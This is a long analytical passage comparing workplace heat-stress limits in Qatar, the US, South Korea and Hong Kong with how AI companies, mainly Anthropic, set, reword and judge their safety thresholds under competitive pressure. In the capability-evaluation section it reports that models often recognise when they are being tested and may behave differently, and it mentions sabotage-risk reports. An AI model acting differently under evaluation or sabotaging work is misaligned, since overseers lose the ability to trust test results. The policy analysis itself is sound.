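Gan also separates the reasons for racing. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Under the common rule, a month has to lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing lab requires about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 7.5 from the prize.

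These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario and set the pull of the prize so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. The large share for competition is therefore partly built into the model. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a racing lab requires 1.7 points instead of 8.3. The model assumes the labs are equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals.

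Experiments can show whether people behave as such models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player race game that Domingos and Han designed. In each round, a player chooses Safe, which adds 1 step of progress, or Unsafe, which adds 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe always gives a higher payoff within a round, but each Unsafe choice raises the player's risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to what their opponent had just done and that those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Under these rules, a player can fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the opponent, so those who were behind were not simply the more reckless players. But a player's Unsafe choices in this game endanger only that player, whereas an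 AI catastrophe would also hit the company that had paused.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. The leading state may be strong enough to pause, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners. The paper argues that self-interest could still lead states to a moratorium, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the technology.

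### Telling competition from other causes

A company may override a threshold for reasons that have little to do with rivals. It may have decided the danger is smaller than it thought. It may be unable to afford a stop, just as a builder who has already won the contract may be unable to afford to pay an idle crew. Or a government may want the product and press the company to continue.

These causes can look alike from outside. Suppose that, in Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.4 because the danger turns out to be smaller. Lasting restraint becomes impossible, although the firms and their profits from each level of capability have not changed. An observer who saw only the resulting race might well blame competition. Telling the causes apart requires cases in which one changes and the others stay the same.

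| Cause | When an override becomes more likely | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A rival gains ground or breaks its own promise | A pause that also binds rivals |
| Changed beliefs about the danger | New tests suggest that the threshold is too cautious | Evidence that the danger is as great as before |
| Plain cost | Money runs short or a stop becomes more expensive, with or without rivals | Funds to cover the stop, or cheaper safeguards |
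| Government pressure | Officials demand the product or threaten the company | An end to the demand, or a law that protects the pause |

The reasons a company gives in public are weak evidence of its motives, as when the manager cited the doctor's study to meet a deadline. Internal documents are better, especially if they show how the company judged the danger before it knew what it would lose by stopping. If it lowers its estimate of the danger only after a rival's release, that points to competition, even if it gives only scientific reasons in its announcement. Comparisons help too. If contractors with guaranteed payment and no rivals override heat limits as often as those who must compete for every job, competition is probably not the main cause.

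Causes can also combine, so it may be impossible to say how much of an override was due to competition. In Gan's main example, removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but it closes only 39 per cent of the original gap if the labs already count the full danger of their own research. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will take larger risks for the same prize. Government pressure can also result from competition, if officials fear that a foreign state will get ahead.

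A company's response to a proposed law can show why it hasn't paused. If competition is the only obstacle, the company should welcome a rule that makes every rival pause too. If it thinks the danger is small, or can't afford to stop, it should oppose that rule as firmly as it would a pause of its own. Support is less convincing when the company expects the law to fail, or when the law would burden smaller competitors more.

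## Where the line is drawn and who can move it

A rule that binds every competitor removes one reason to continue past a threshold. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and one set high enough will rarely stop anyone. Employers and AI companies that want to avoid stopping can argue over a threshold before it is set or change it before they reach it, and neither counts as a breach.

### Qatar's limit and the American formula

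Qatar requires work to stop above 32.1 °C WBGT, however light or heavy the work is. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, NIOSH, ties its recommended limit to the heat that the worker's body produces. For acclimatised workers, Jacklitsch and colleagues set the limit at:

WBGT limit = 56.7 − 11.5 × log₁₀ M

Here M is the worker's metabolic rate in watts, averaged over an hour. Moderate labour produces about 300 watts and heavy labour about 415, so the limits are:

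300 W: 56.7 − 11.5 × 2.477 = 28.2 °C

415 W: 56.7 − 11.5 × 2.618 = 26.6 °C

Qatar's limit of 32.1 °C is 3.9 degrees above the first figure and 5.5 degrees above the second. Each doubling of the metabolic rate lowers the NIOSH limit by about 3.5 degrees. The formula gives 32.1 °C at about 138 watts, only a little more than an office worker produces at rest. For workers not yet acclimatised, NIOSH uses a stricter formula, 59.9 − 14.1 × log₁₀ M, which gives 25.0 °C at 300 watts and 23.0 °C at 415.

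These gaps exaggerate how much stricter the American advice is, because Qatar's number is the heat above which nobody may work at all, while NIOSH's formula gives the highest heat in which a healthy worker can work for the whole hour. Above NIOSH's limit, the employer should change the work, for instance by adding rest, shade or cooling. NIOSH also publishes higher limits for people who work only 45, 30 or 15 minutes of each hour.

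NIOSH used to recommend ceilings too, but dropped them in 2016 after reviewers questioned the data behind them. Jacklitsch and colleagues note that many acclimatised people work above the old ceilings without harm. The change loosened the recommendation, but outside experts prompted it, and NIOSH did not have to pay crews while they were idle.

A fairer comparison is with the hottest conditions in which a work-rest schedule allows any work. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, publishes such a schedule for acclimatised workers. Flouris, Ioannou and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of occupational heat strain and mitigation strategies in Qatar*, reproduce it:

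| Share of each hour spent working | Light work | Moderate work | Heavy work | Very heavy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 31.0 °C | 28.0 °C | none | none |
| 50–75% | 31.0 °C | 29.0 °C | 27.5 °C | none |
| 25–50% | 32.0 °C | 30.0 °C | 29.0 °C | 28.0 °C |
| Up to 25% | 32.5 °C | 31.5 °C | 30.5 °C | 30.0 °C |

At 32 °C, the schedule allows light work for up to half of each hour and no moderate or heavy work. Qatar's limit would let a crew dig for the full hour. Even on the fairer comparison, Qatar's limit is 0.6 degrees too high for moderate work and 1.6 degrees too high for heavy work.

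*Critical Assessment of the Recommended Alert Limit Curves for Occupational Heat Exposure* (2025), a study from Indiana University, tested NIOSH's stricter limits on unacclimatised adults. In one set of four-hour trials, the volunteers worked at 413 watts for half of each hour at 31.6 °C, half a degree below Qatar's limit, and their core temperature rose above 38 °C in every trial. In the trials that kept to NIOSH's limits, which included lighter work at the same 31.6 °C, core temperature averaged 37.6 °C. A bricklayer who has spent months in the Gulf would cope better than these volunteers, but one who arrived last week might not, and Qatar's limit is the same for both.

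### The dispute over 32.1 °C

In *Gulf States* (2024), Human Rights Watch says Qatar's limit is too high to protect workers effectively. It wants Gulf governments to set limits according to the intensity of the work and to impose rest schedules based on those limits. It cites published research and its interviews with more than a hundred migrant workers in the region, who described fainting, vomiting and nosebleeds. Such interviews show that heat is making people ill, but they don't show the heat reading at which this happens, and Human Rights Watch does not propose a number.

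The 2019 study provides the best defence of the limit, although Flouris and colleagues did not propose stopping work at 32.1 °C. On their scale of heat risk, it is the boundary between "high" and "extreme". They followed 125 workers over 5,500 working hours on a World Cup stadium site and a small farm. The workers' core temperature averaged 37.3 °C and, under their usual routines, was above 38 °C for only about 5 per cent of their working time. Flouris and colleagues attribute this to self-pacing. On their regular shifts, the construction workers spent about 60 per cent of their time on breaks they chose themselves, and most of their work was light.

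If people slow down as the heat rises, a limit calculated for steady heavy labour will stop work that is not dangerous. A lower limit would also stop much more work. The workers in the study spent 33 per cent of their time in the sun above 32.1 °C and another 22 per cent between 31.1 and 32.1 °C, so lowering the limit by about one degree would have raised the share of that time lost from a third to more than half.

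But the defence depends on workers being free to slow down. On the farm, where workers felt less able to take breaks, unplanned breaks took up only 23 per cent of the shift. The farm workers spent 8 per cent of their time above 38 °C, against 3 per cent or less on the construction site, and two thirds of them thought their conditions were dangerous. One worker told Human Rights Watch that the foreman threatened to deduct three days' wages if the crew slowed down in the heat. Qatar's decision gives workers the right to stop work, but it doesn't protect those who are too afraid to use that right.

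The stadium was also a favourable place to test self-pacing. It had shaded areas every 100 to 200 metres, air-conditioned rest areas, medical checks and a large staff of safety officers. Flouris and colleagues point out that the summer of 2019 was about 6 °C cooler than the historical record. The labour ministry and the body organising the World Cup helped conceive the study, although a Greek university laboratory carried it out independently.

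The evidence supports 32.1 °C as an emergency limit in addition to a rest schedule, but not as the rule's only number. Someone digging at 31 °C needs long rests, and in Qatar getting them depends on the employer's own risk assessment and on whether the worker dares to stop.

None of the tests for an override would detect a limit that was set too high from the start. Qatar had no heat-index limit before 2021, so adopting one made its law stricter, and there is no earlier limit to compare it with. To see how cost affects such a limit, one has to look at the arguments made before it was adopted.

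### South Korea, Hong Kong and the United States

South Korea's labour ministry drafted a rule requiring at least 20 minutes' rest every two hours once the apparent temperature, which combines heat and humidity, reached 33 °C. A government committee that screens new regulations rejected the draft in April 2025 and again in May, objecting that a uniform requirement would be too great a burden on small firms. An amended safety law that took effect on 1 June gave employers a general duty to protect workers from heat, but no rule specified when rest had to begin.

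A new president took office that month. In early July, during a heatwave, a 23-year-old Vietnamese worker died on a building site in Gumi. The committee approved the rule on 11 July, with the 20 minutes and the 33 °C unchanged, and it took effect six days later. New evidence about the 33 °C threshold can hardly explain the reversal. The committee had objected to the expense, and it dropped that objection once the danger was in the news.

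The delay affected a worker in June much as an employer ignoring the rule would have, though it was not an override, because South Korea had not yet promised anyone rest at 33 °C. It was also easier to defend, since a committee can ask for another draft without arguing that heat is harmless.

Since May 2023, Hong Kong's Labour Department has issued an amber, red or black warning when a local heat index reaches 30, 32 or 34. The recommended rest in each hour increases with the warning level and the workload, which avoids the main weakness of Qatar's single limit. However, the scheme is guidance, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. The department was also able to revise the scheme in 2024, after a single summer, without asking the legislature. It can therefore correct mistakes easily, but it can as easily give in to employers who find the warnings inconvenient.

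In the United States, OSHA proposed a national heat rule in August 2024. Employers would have to provide water and places to cool down once the heat index, a measure of temperature and humidity, reached 80 °F (27 °C). From 90 °F (32 °C), they would also have to give workers a paid 15-minute break at least every two hours. Employers could instead use WBGT, with the two triggers calculated from NIOSH's formulas. For an acclimatised worker doing heavy labour, the breaks would begin at a WBGT of 26.6 °C, 5.5 degrees below the point where Qatar stops work.

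The American proposal would begin protecting people much earlier, but it isn't stricter overall, because it would let them work seven eighths of the time at temperatures that would stop work at a site in Doha. A government that wants to limit the cost of a heat rule can raise the threshold or weaken what employers must do once it is reached, and anyone who compares only the temperatures will miss the weaker requirements.

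Evidence suggests that NIOSH's limits are set at roughly the right level. *Evaluation of Occupational Exposure Limits for Heat Stress in Outdoor Workers* compares them with conditions in 25 cases of heat illness between 2011 and 2016, using records from the nearest weather station. Conditions exceeded the limits in all 14 fatal cases and in eight of the 11 nonfatal ones. The comparison cannot show how many people worked above the limits unharmed, so employers can still argue that the triggers are too cautious.

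OSHA held public hearings on its proposal in the summer of 2025. Late that year, Republicans in the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 6213, a bill to stop OSHA from finalising the proposal.

Some states have also taken the decision away from local governments. A 2023 Texas law targeted local labour rules such as those in Austin and Dallas, which had required a ten-minute break every four hours for construction workers. In 2024, while Miami-Dade County was considering its own heat rule, Florida barred cities and counties from requiring more heat protection than state or federal law does. Neither state had a general heat standard for private employers. Supporters of such laws argue that firms should not face different rules in every city, but a single statewide heat standard would also solve that problem.

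### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

Employers, unions and officials argue over heat limits largely in public. AI companies write their own thresholds, and outsiders learn of changes mainly from the new text and any accompanying explanation. Anthropic keeps the most detailed public log, so outsiders know more about its edits than about its rivals'.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. A model that reached it would need the third level of safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would now lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require ASL-3. The company said it no longer thought autonomy at that level was dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

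Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy, without first updating the policy. It disclosed this in the same month and acknowledged that the old text could be read as requiring an update first. It believed the new tasks were a better test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. They may well have been, but a company that can replace both the test and the consequence of failing it has a great deal of control over the result.

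The October update also made the policy stricter in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. It replaced fixed tests with a requirement that the company argue a model was still far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, but left outsiders without a stated score that would count as crossing a threshold.

Anthropic next changed its policy on safety levels that did not yet exist. It had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would not be writing the rules for a dangerous model after building it. In March 2025, it dropped this promise because, it said, dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also partly defined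 the higher levels by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

Less than two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the security standard ASL-3 required so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks than through stolen models, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The threshold stayed the same but the required response became easier to deliver, much as a builder might keep the 32 °C limit but shorten the rest breaks.

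By 2026, Anthropic had stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would need, calling such lists "overly rigid". It says a developer should instead make a strong argument that its models are safe, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument.

### Rewording the threshold for automated research

Three of the four revisions that Anthropic made between February and July 2026 reworded a threshold. One, in May, concerned new biological and chemical weapons. The other two concerned the threshold for models that automate AI research, which matters because such models could help build their successors faster than people can check them.

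In February, the text referred to AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or merely doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic said it meant the pace at which AI improves.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling how much researchers get done. In the company's example, developers normally triple the computing power they use each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who get twice as much done will not necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

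In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold compares the overall pace of progress with the earlier pace, rather than with what people would have managed without AI. If progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains also make ninefold. But the overall pace is the same as before, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect one. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something measurable.

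Anthropic would also cross the threshold, whatever the pace of progress, if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company could come close to this while still employing people for the few tasks its models do badly.

### Applying the tests for an override

Anthropic's board must approve every edit, and the company logs each one publicly, so the edits score the same on approval and disclosure and differ mainly on the other three tests.

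| Test | Autonomy checkpoint, October 2024 | Next-level tests dropped, March 2025 | Research threshold reworded, April and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the threshold already near? | Unclear | Yes, ASL-3 followed in May | Probably; an earlier version was already hard to rule out |
| Looser or tighter? | Looser on autonomy, tighter on AI research | Looser on tests, with one threshold added | Looser than the widest reading of the old text |
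| New evidence about the danger? | A changed judgment, with little published evidence | None | None |

The autonomy checkpoint looks most like a justified revision. Anthropic's reason concerned the danger, so it would hold even if safeguards took no time or money, and Anthropic added a new threshold at the same time. But it published its conclusion without evidence comparable to what the manager had in the invented case of the building company. When that manager raised the limit in January, the crew could be shown the doctor's measurements.

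Anthropic came closest to an override when it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. It did so shortly before the promise fell due, and its reason concerned the convenience of the policy's structure. That reason would make sense at any time, though, and abilities may not come in distinct levels. Keeping the promise also might not have delayed a model for long, since writing tests takes less work than building safeguards. But the promise was meant to make the company plan ahead, and Anthropic dropped it at the first level where it would have mattered.

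The 2026 rewordings are harder to judge because the old text was ambiguous. Suppose the building company's rule sets a limit of 32 °C without specifying whether to measure in the sun or the shade. In a hot June, the manager announces that the limit always referred to the shade. He may be telling the truth, and a clear rule is better than a vague one, but he has resolved the ambiguity in favor of keeping the crew working, at a time when the answer matters. If the temperature in the sun had already passed 32 °C, he would have bent the limit.

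No public evidence shows that an Anthropic model had crossed the threshold on any reading, so the rewordings do not amount to a bend. The company also had less to gain from them than a year earlier, because in February it had dropped its promise to pause. Crossing the threshold now mainly commits Anthropic to pursue goals in its published safety plan, as Williams and Freund explain. It can also require an outside review of the company's risk report if the public version leaves out important information.

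The definition still matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only to models that cross this threshold. The company could remove most doubt about its motives by having an outside body settle such ambiguities or, until it finished the new wording, by treating the threshold as crossed if any reasonable reading of the definition supported that.

### New lower levels and missing responses

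In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower capability levels beneath the critical ones in its framework. This commits the company to paying attention earlier, but it can weaken the framework if the lower levels carry mild duties and the company then becomes slower to declare that a model has reached the critical level. Similarly, a building company that adds an extra water break at 30 °C has improved its rule only if the crew still stops at 32 °C. DeepMind's addition passes the tests as long as the critical levels and the responses to them stay the same.

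OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards that would end a halt at its "Critical" level. This is not an override, because no text has changed. The default is also strict, since OpenAI would have to stop in the meantime. In South Korea, by contrast, employers could lawfully keep people working without the new rest breaks while officials argued over the details in June 2025.

Once the halt began, OpenAI would have to write the standard for resuming while its most capable model sat idle and its rivals caught up, and its own chief executive would decide whether the standard was good enough. A manager who sets a heat limit after seeing the week's forecast is in the same position. A standard written now could turn out to be wrong, since nobody has yet had to make such a model safe. But if OpenAI later had to loosen it, outsiders could at least compare the new version with the original.

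## Judging whether the line has been crossed

Even a well-chosen threshold stops nobody until someone decides that conditions have passed it. The example building site, with a WBGT of 32.2 °C, was just above Qatar's limit of 32.1 °C. If its globe reads 44 °C instead of 45 °C, the index becomes:

0.7 × 28 + 0.2 × 44 + 0.1 × 36 = 19.6 + 8.8 + 3.6 = 32.0 °C

The bricklayers keep working, although they are in practically the same danger. They would also keep working if the wet-bulb thermometer read 0.3 degrees too low.

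### Errors in a heat reading

Errors of this size are easy to make. *Heat Stress Prevention and Management in the Construction Industry* reports that the globe and the wet bulb take at least 20 minutes to adjust to their surroundings, and warns that measuring for less than an hour may understate the heat. Some of the studies it reviewed measured for only 15 or 30 minutes.

The weather can also change quickly. Grundstein, Yeargin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the influence of a permanent shade pavilion structure on WBGT*, compared a sports field in Georgia with the space under a large roof beside it. Around noon on a mostly clear day, passing clouds lowered the wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT) on the field from above 30 °C to below 28 °C, and it rose again when the sky cleared. A manager who needs only one reading rather than an hourly average can get a lower one by waiting for a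 cloud.

The instrument's position matters even more. On average, Grundstein and colleagues found the index 4.1 degrees lower under the roof. Under the heat rules for Georgia's high-school sports, practice could have gone ahead unchanged at 96 per cent of the readings in the shade, but at only 36 per cent of those in the sun. OSHA therefore tells employers to put the instrument close to the work, and in the sun if the work is in the sun. In Qatar, Flouris and colleagues found that a third of the working time in the sun was above 32.1 °C, but only 1 per cent of the time indoors or in the shade, so a foreman who always measured in the shade would hardly ever have had to stop work.

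### Choosing an index and a weather station

An accurate reading can still mislead if the index leaves out part of the danger. On 26 July 2026, Las Vegas reached 111 °F (44 °C) and Orlando 97 °F (36 °C), yet the Heat Index, which ignores direct sun, gave both cities the same level of alarm. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026) uses the two cities to argue that an employer's choice between this index and wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT) may matter more than the regulation.

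In the American study of 25 heat-illness cases, all 14 deaths occurred above NIOSH's WBGT limits, but the Heat Index was below 91 °F (33 °C) in six of them, according to the trade magazine ISHN. OSHA's guidance associated such readings with "lower" risk unless there were other dangers, such as direct sun or strenuous work. An employer who looked only at the Heat Index would therefore have judged the risk to be lower in those six cases.

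Using an official weather station prevents the foreman from choosing where to measure. Flouris and colleagues compared readings from Qatar's national stations with readings from instruments at the sites they studied, and found that the stations matched site conditions "fairly accurately". They concluded that employers could use an index based on station data to adjust their precautions. But they also found that heat stress varied considerably between jobs, shifts and sites, so a national figure may be wrong for a particular crew even if it is accurate on average.

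Heat on site can be well above the official reading. *On-site WBGT at infant height in a childcare facility during peak summer* found that WBGT in the sun at a Japanese childcare centre averaged 2.7 degrees above the official figure for a station 9.3 km away. The instruments stood only half a metre above the ground, so the difference might be smaller for an adult. Wei's (2026) research review, *Heat-health warning systems for outdoor workers*, warns that stations can miss direct sun, blocked airflow and heat from equipment.

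In June 2023, a 29-year-old South Korean who collected shopping carts in a Costco car park died after working at an air temperature of 33 °C. Kim and Lee, in *Beyond Metric-Centric Adaptation*, describe the car park as a heat trap, with hot asphalt, engine fumes and little moving air. They give no temperature reading from inside it, so we can't tell how far the official temperature was off. The man had repeatedly complained that his chest felt heavy and that he couldn't breathe. Kim and Lee argue that employers and officials should treat such complaints as evidence of danger alongside instrument readings. Complaints can reveal danger where nobody has measured the heat, but a worker may already be ill by the time he complains.

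Qatar's rule refers both to approved instruments at the workplace and to a figure that the ministry announces. A site reading is more accurate if the employer takes it honestly, while the ministry's figure is harder to manipulate. If employers were free to use whichever was lower, they could continue work when the higher figure would require them to stop.

### Deciding how hard the work is

Where limits depend on effort, someone also has to judge how hard people are working. Slides from the University of South Florida (2018) describe the worker's metabolic rate as possibly the "largest source of error in heat stress assessment". Under NIOSH's formula, an employer who classes heavy work as moderate raises the limit by 1.6 degrees. The globe thermometer would have to be off by eight degrees to change the index that much.

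In Hong Kong, where the recommended rest depends on the workload, a union federation and a workers' health centre interviewed more than 100 construction and cleaning workers and 36 employers in 2023. RTHK, the public broadcaster, reported that both groups were unsure which workload category applied (*Workers and employees 'differ over heat stress'*, 2023). The survey was small and its organisers represent workers, but employers had little reason to pretend to be confused.

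Some employers also thought that handing out a portable fan was enough. The unionist lawmaker Lam Chun-sing told RTHK that a fan could justify less rest in the first hour, but that its battery might be dead by the second. The worker's rest period would then be based on cooling they no longer had.

A single limit for everybody avoids these arguments but fits many workers badly. Wei finds no proof that either fixed or adjusted limits are better in general, and suggests a fixed minimum for everyone, with tested adjustments added for particular tasks. The minimum would still give some protection to a crew whose foreman had put its work in the wrong category.

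### How a capability evaluation works

A company can't directly measure how much an AI model would help someone trying to build a weapon, so it has to infer this from a series of tests called a capability evaluation. The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a quick check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one the company had fully tested. A model could qualify through a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method, or through six months of improvements in how people use and fine-tune models.

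If the model needed full testing, staff mapped the most likely routes to a catastrophe, including who might attempt it and which skills those people lacked. They then tested the model for those skills. They had to assume that an attacker might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so they tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They also tried to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by using expert prompts, extra tools and further training. Finally, they forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

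The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic aimed to finish all this within about a month.

A test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities gives too low a result, like a globe thermometer read before it has settled. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that models also often recognise that they are being tested. They may therefore behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

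### What a passed test leaves open

A model that can't answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, so failing an easy test is good evidence that the risk is low. Passing is weak evidence either way, because written tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work demands, and a beginner may not notice when the model's advice is wrong.

Models reached that point in early 2025. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from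 its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off, while the others had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on many intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

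The trial could have underestimated the danger, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the tools better. It could also have overestimated the danger, because the participants received a working laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain. Even an exact figure might not have shown whether the line had been crossed, because Anthropic's 2025 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and the company did not specify in its policy whether 1.4 times as much success would be significant.

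### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic called this gap between evidence of low risk and evidence of high risk a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, which it did not name, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

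Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty. METR counts four new frontier models that launched during their trial. When they published in February 2026, Anthropic had reached Claude Opus 4.6, but the participants had spent most of the trial using models no newer than Opus 4. Results this late are as little use for judging whether the line has been crossed as a six-month-old temperature reading would be to a foreman.

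In METR's post, one of the trial's organisers puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year to prepare and run. The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year, with companies using quick tests on individual models in between. The tr
ials' results would still arrive late, but they would show how far to trust the quick tests.

The problem extends beyond biology. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

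Ambiguity also undermined Anthropic's hope that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act too. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same. The company says the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. However, a footnote in its May 2025 policy had already warned of a possible "substantial period" in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

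### Two rules for doubtful cases

When the evidence is unclear, a company can act as if its model has crossed the threshold, or it can carry on until someone proves that it has. Anthropic took the first, more cautious approach in its 2025 policy. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. It activated stricter safeguards that May for this reason.

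The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Heat Stress and Heat Strain* has similar instructions for employers whose workers wear clothing that isn't in its table of adjustments, such as fully enclosed suits. These employers should assume some risk and, unless they have a better method of analysis, monitor the workers' bodies and symptoms directly.

An invented example shows the errors each rule produces. Suppose companies test 100 models, 20 of which have crossed a threshold. The tests correctly clear 50 models and correctly identify eight as having crossed. The other 42 are doubtful; 12 have crossed and 30 have not, but nobody can tell which.

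| Result | Act as if crossed | Carry on until proved |
|---|---|---|
| Models paused | 50 | 8 |
| Needless pauses | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous models released without safeguards | 0 | 12 |

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each error does. If a pause does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model does an expected 10, pausing all 42 doubtful models does 42 units of harm. Releasing them does 120, because 12 of them are dangerous. The cautious rule is much better, even though 30 of its 42 extra pauses are unnecessary.

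Suppose competition raises the cost of a pause to 3, because rivals win customers while a model is held back. Pausing the 42 models then costs 126, slightly more than the harm of 120, so the companies do better by carrying on, even though the tests are as accurate and the models as dangerous as before. If the companies bear only half of the harm, they will prefer to carry on once a pause costs more than about 1.4.

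The choice of rule also affects how hard a company tries to find out whether it has crossed the line. Under the cautious rule, doubt leads to expensive pauses, so a company gains from tests that clear its safe models. A better test can only reveal a reason to stop if the rule is permissive, so a company under pressure from rivals may prefer not to run it.

A company can sometimes make a reasonable case for carrying on. METR argues that a few months of higher risk between trials may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. This argument fails if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't take it back, or if the possible harm in the meantime is too great. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. That would make caution less disruptive, since a company with safeguards ready can switch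 them on instead of pausing.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), applies different standards of proof to different dangers. The threshold for automating AI research, which triggers Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model, is met if the company determines that its models fit the definition. The 2025 policy required the company to assume the worst in doubtful cases, but nothing in the current wording for this threshold does, so the burden of proof has moved. The policy remains cautious about sabotage, where the threshold is met once it is "plausible" that AI systems could sabotage important work.

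### Whether measurement or competition is the main cause

Anthropic's account could be read as suggesting that thresholds fail mainly because nobody can measure capabilities well enough. If the test results had been clear, other companies and governments might have agreed to act, and no developer would have had to pause alone. In the assurance game between two developers, solid evidence of danger could make each more confident that the other would stop. This is conjecture, because no AI company has yet produced such evidence and seen how its rivals respond.

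Anthropic's conduct suggests that cost mattered more than ambiguity. In 2025 it was unsure about the risk from biological weapons but added safeguards anyway, which it says it managed alone and at reasonable cost. It expected the safeguards for more capable models to be much harder, and perhaps impossible without help from others. It attributed the 2026 rewrite to that difficulty, political opposition to regulation, and ambiguity. In the policy, Anthropic describes the decision to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry as "driven by a collective action problem", meaning that one developer's caution achieves little if others carry on. This is the company's account of its own conduct, but it had good reason to prefer ambiguity as the explanation, because poor tests are less embarrassing than fear of rivals.

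Qatar's 2007 ban on midday work provides a further check, because following it required no thermometer. Even so, Flouris and colleagues report that inspectors closed 310 worksites for violating it during one 11-week season. We can't tell from the closures whether the employers feared competitors or wanted to avoid paying idle crews, but uncertainty about the temperature was not the reason. Wei likewise stresses that work may not change even when an accurate warning reaches a workplace.

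The 42 doubtful models help to separate the effects of poor measurement from those of competition. If perfect tests identified the 12 dangerous ones, companies that lose 3 per pause would lose 36 to avoid harm of 120, so they would keep to the threshold despite the competition. But if rivalry raised the loss per pause above 10, the harm from each dangerous model, companies that compared only these two amounts would release even a model they knew to be dangerous. Better measurement can therefore determine whether companies pause when competition is moderate, but not when it is intense.

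Competition also makes the measurements worse. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, according to METR, while a careful trial takes months. A developer without close rivals could wait for the results, but for one in a race, waiting eight weeks would itself amount to a pause, which the company would have to accept before knowing whether the model had crossed the line.

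## Carrying on after the line is crossed

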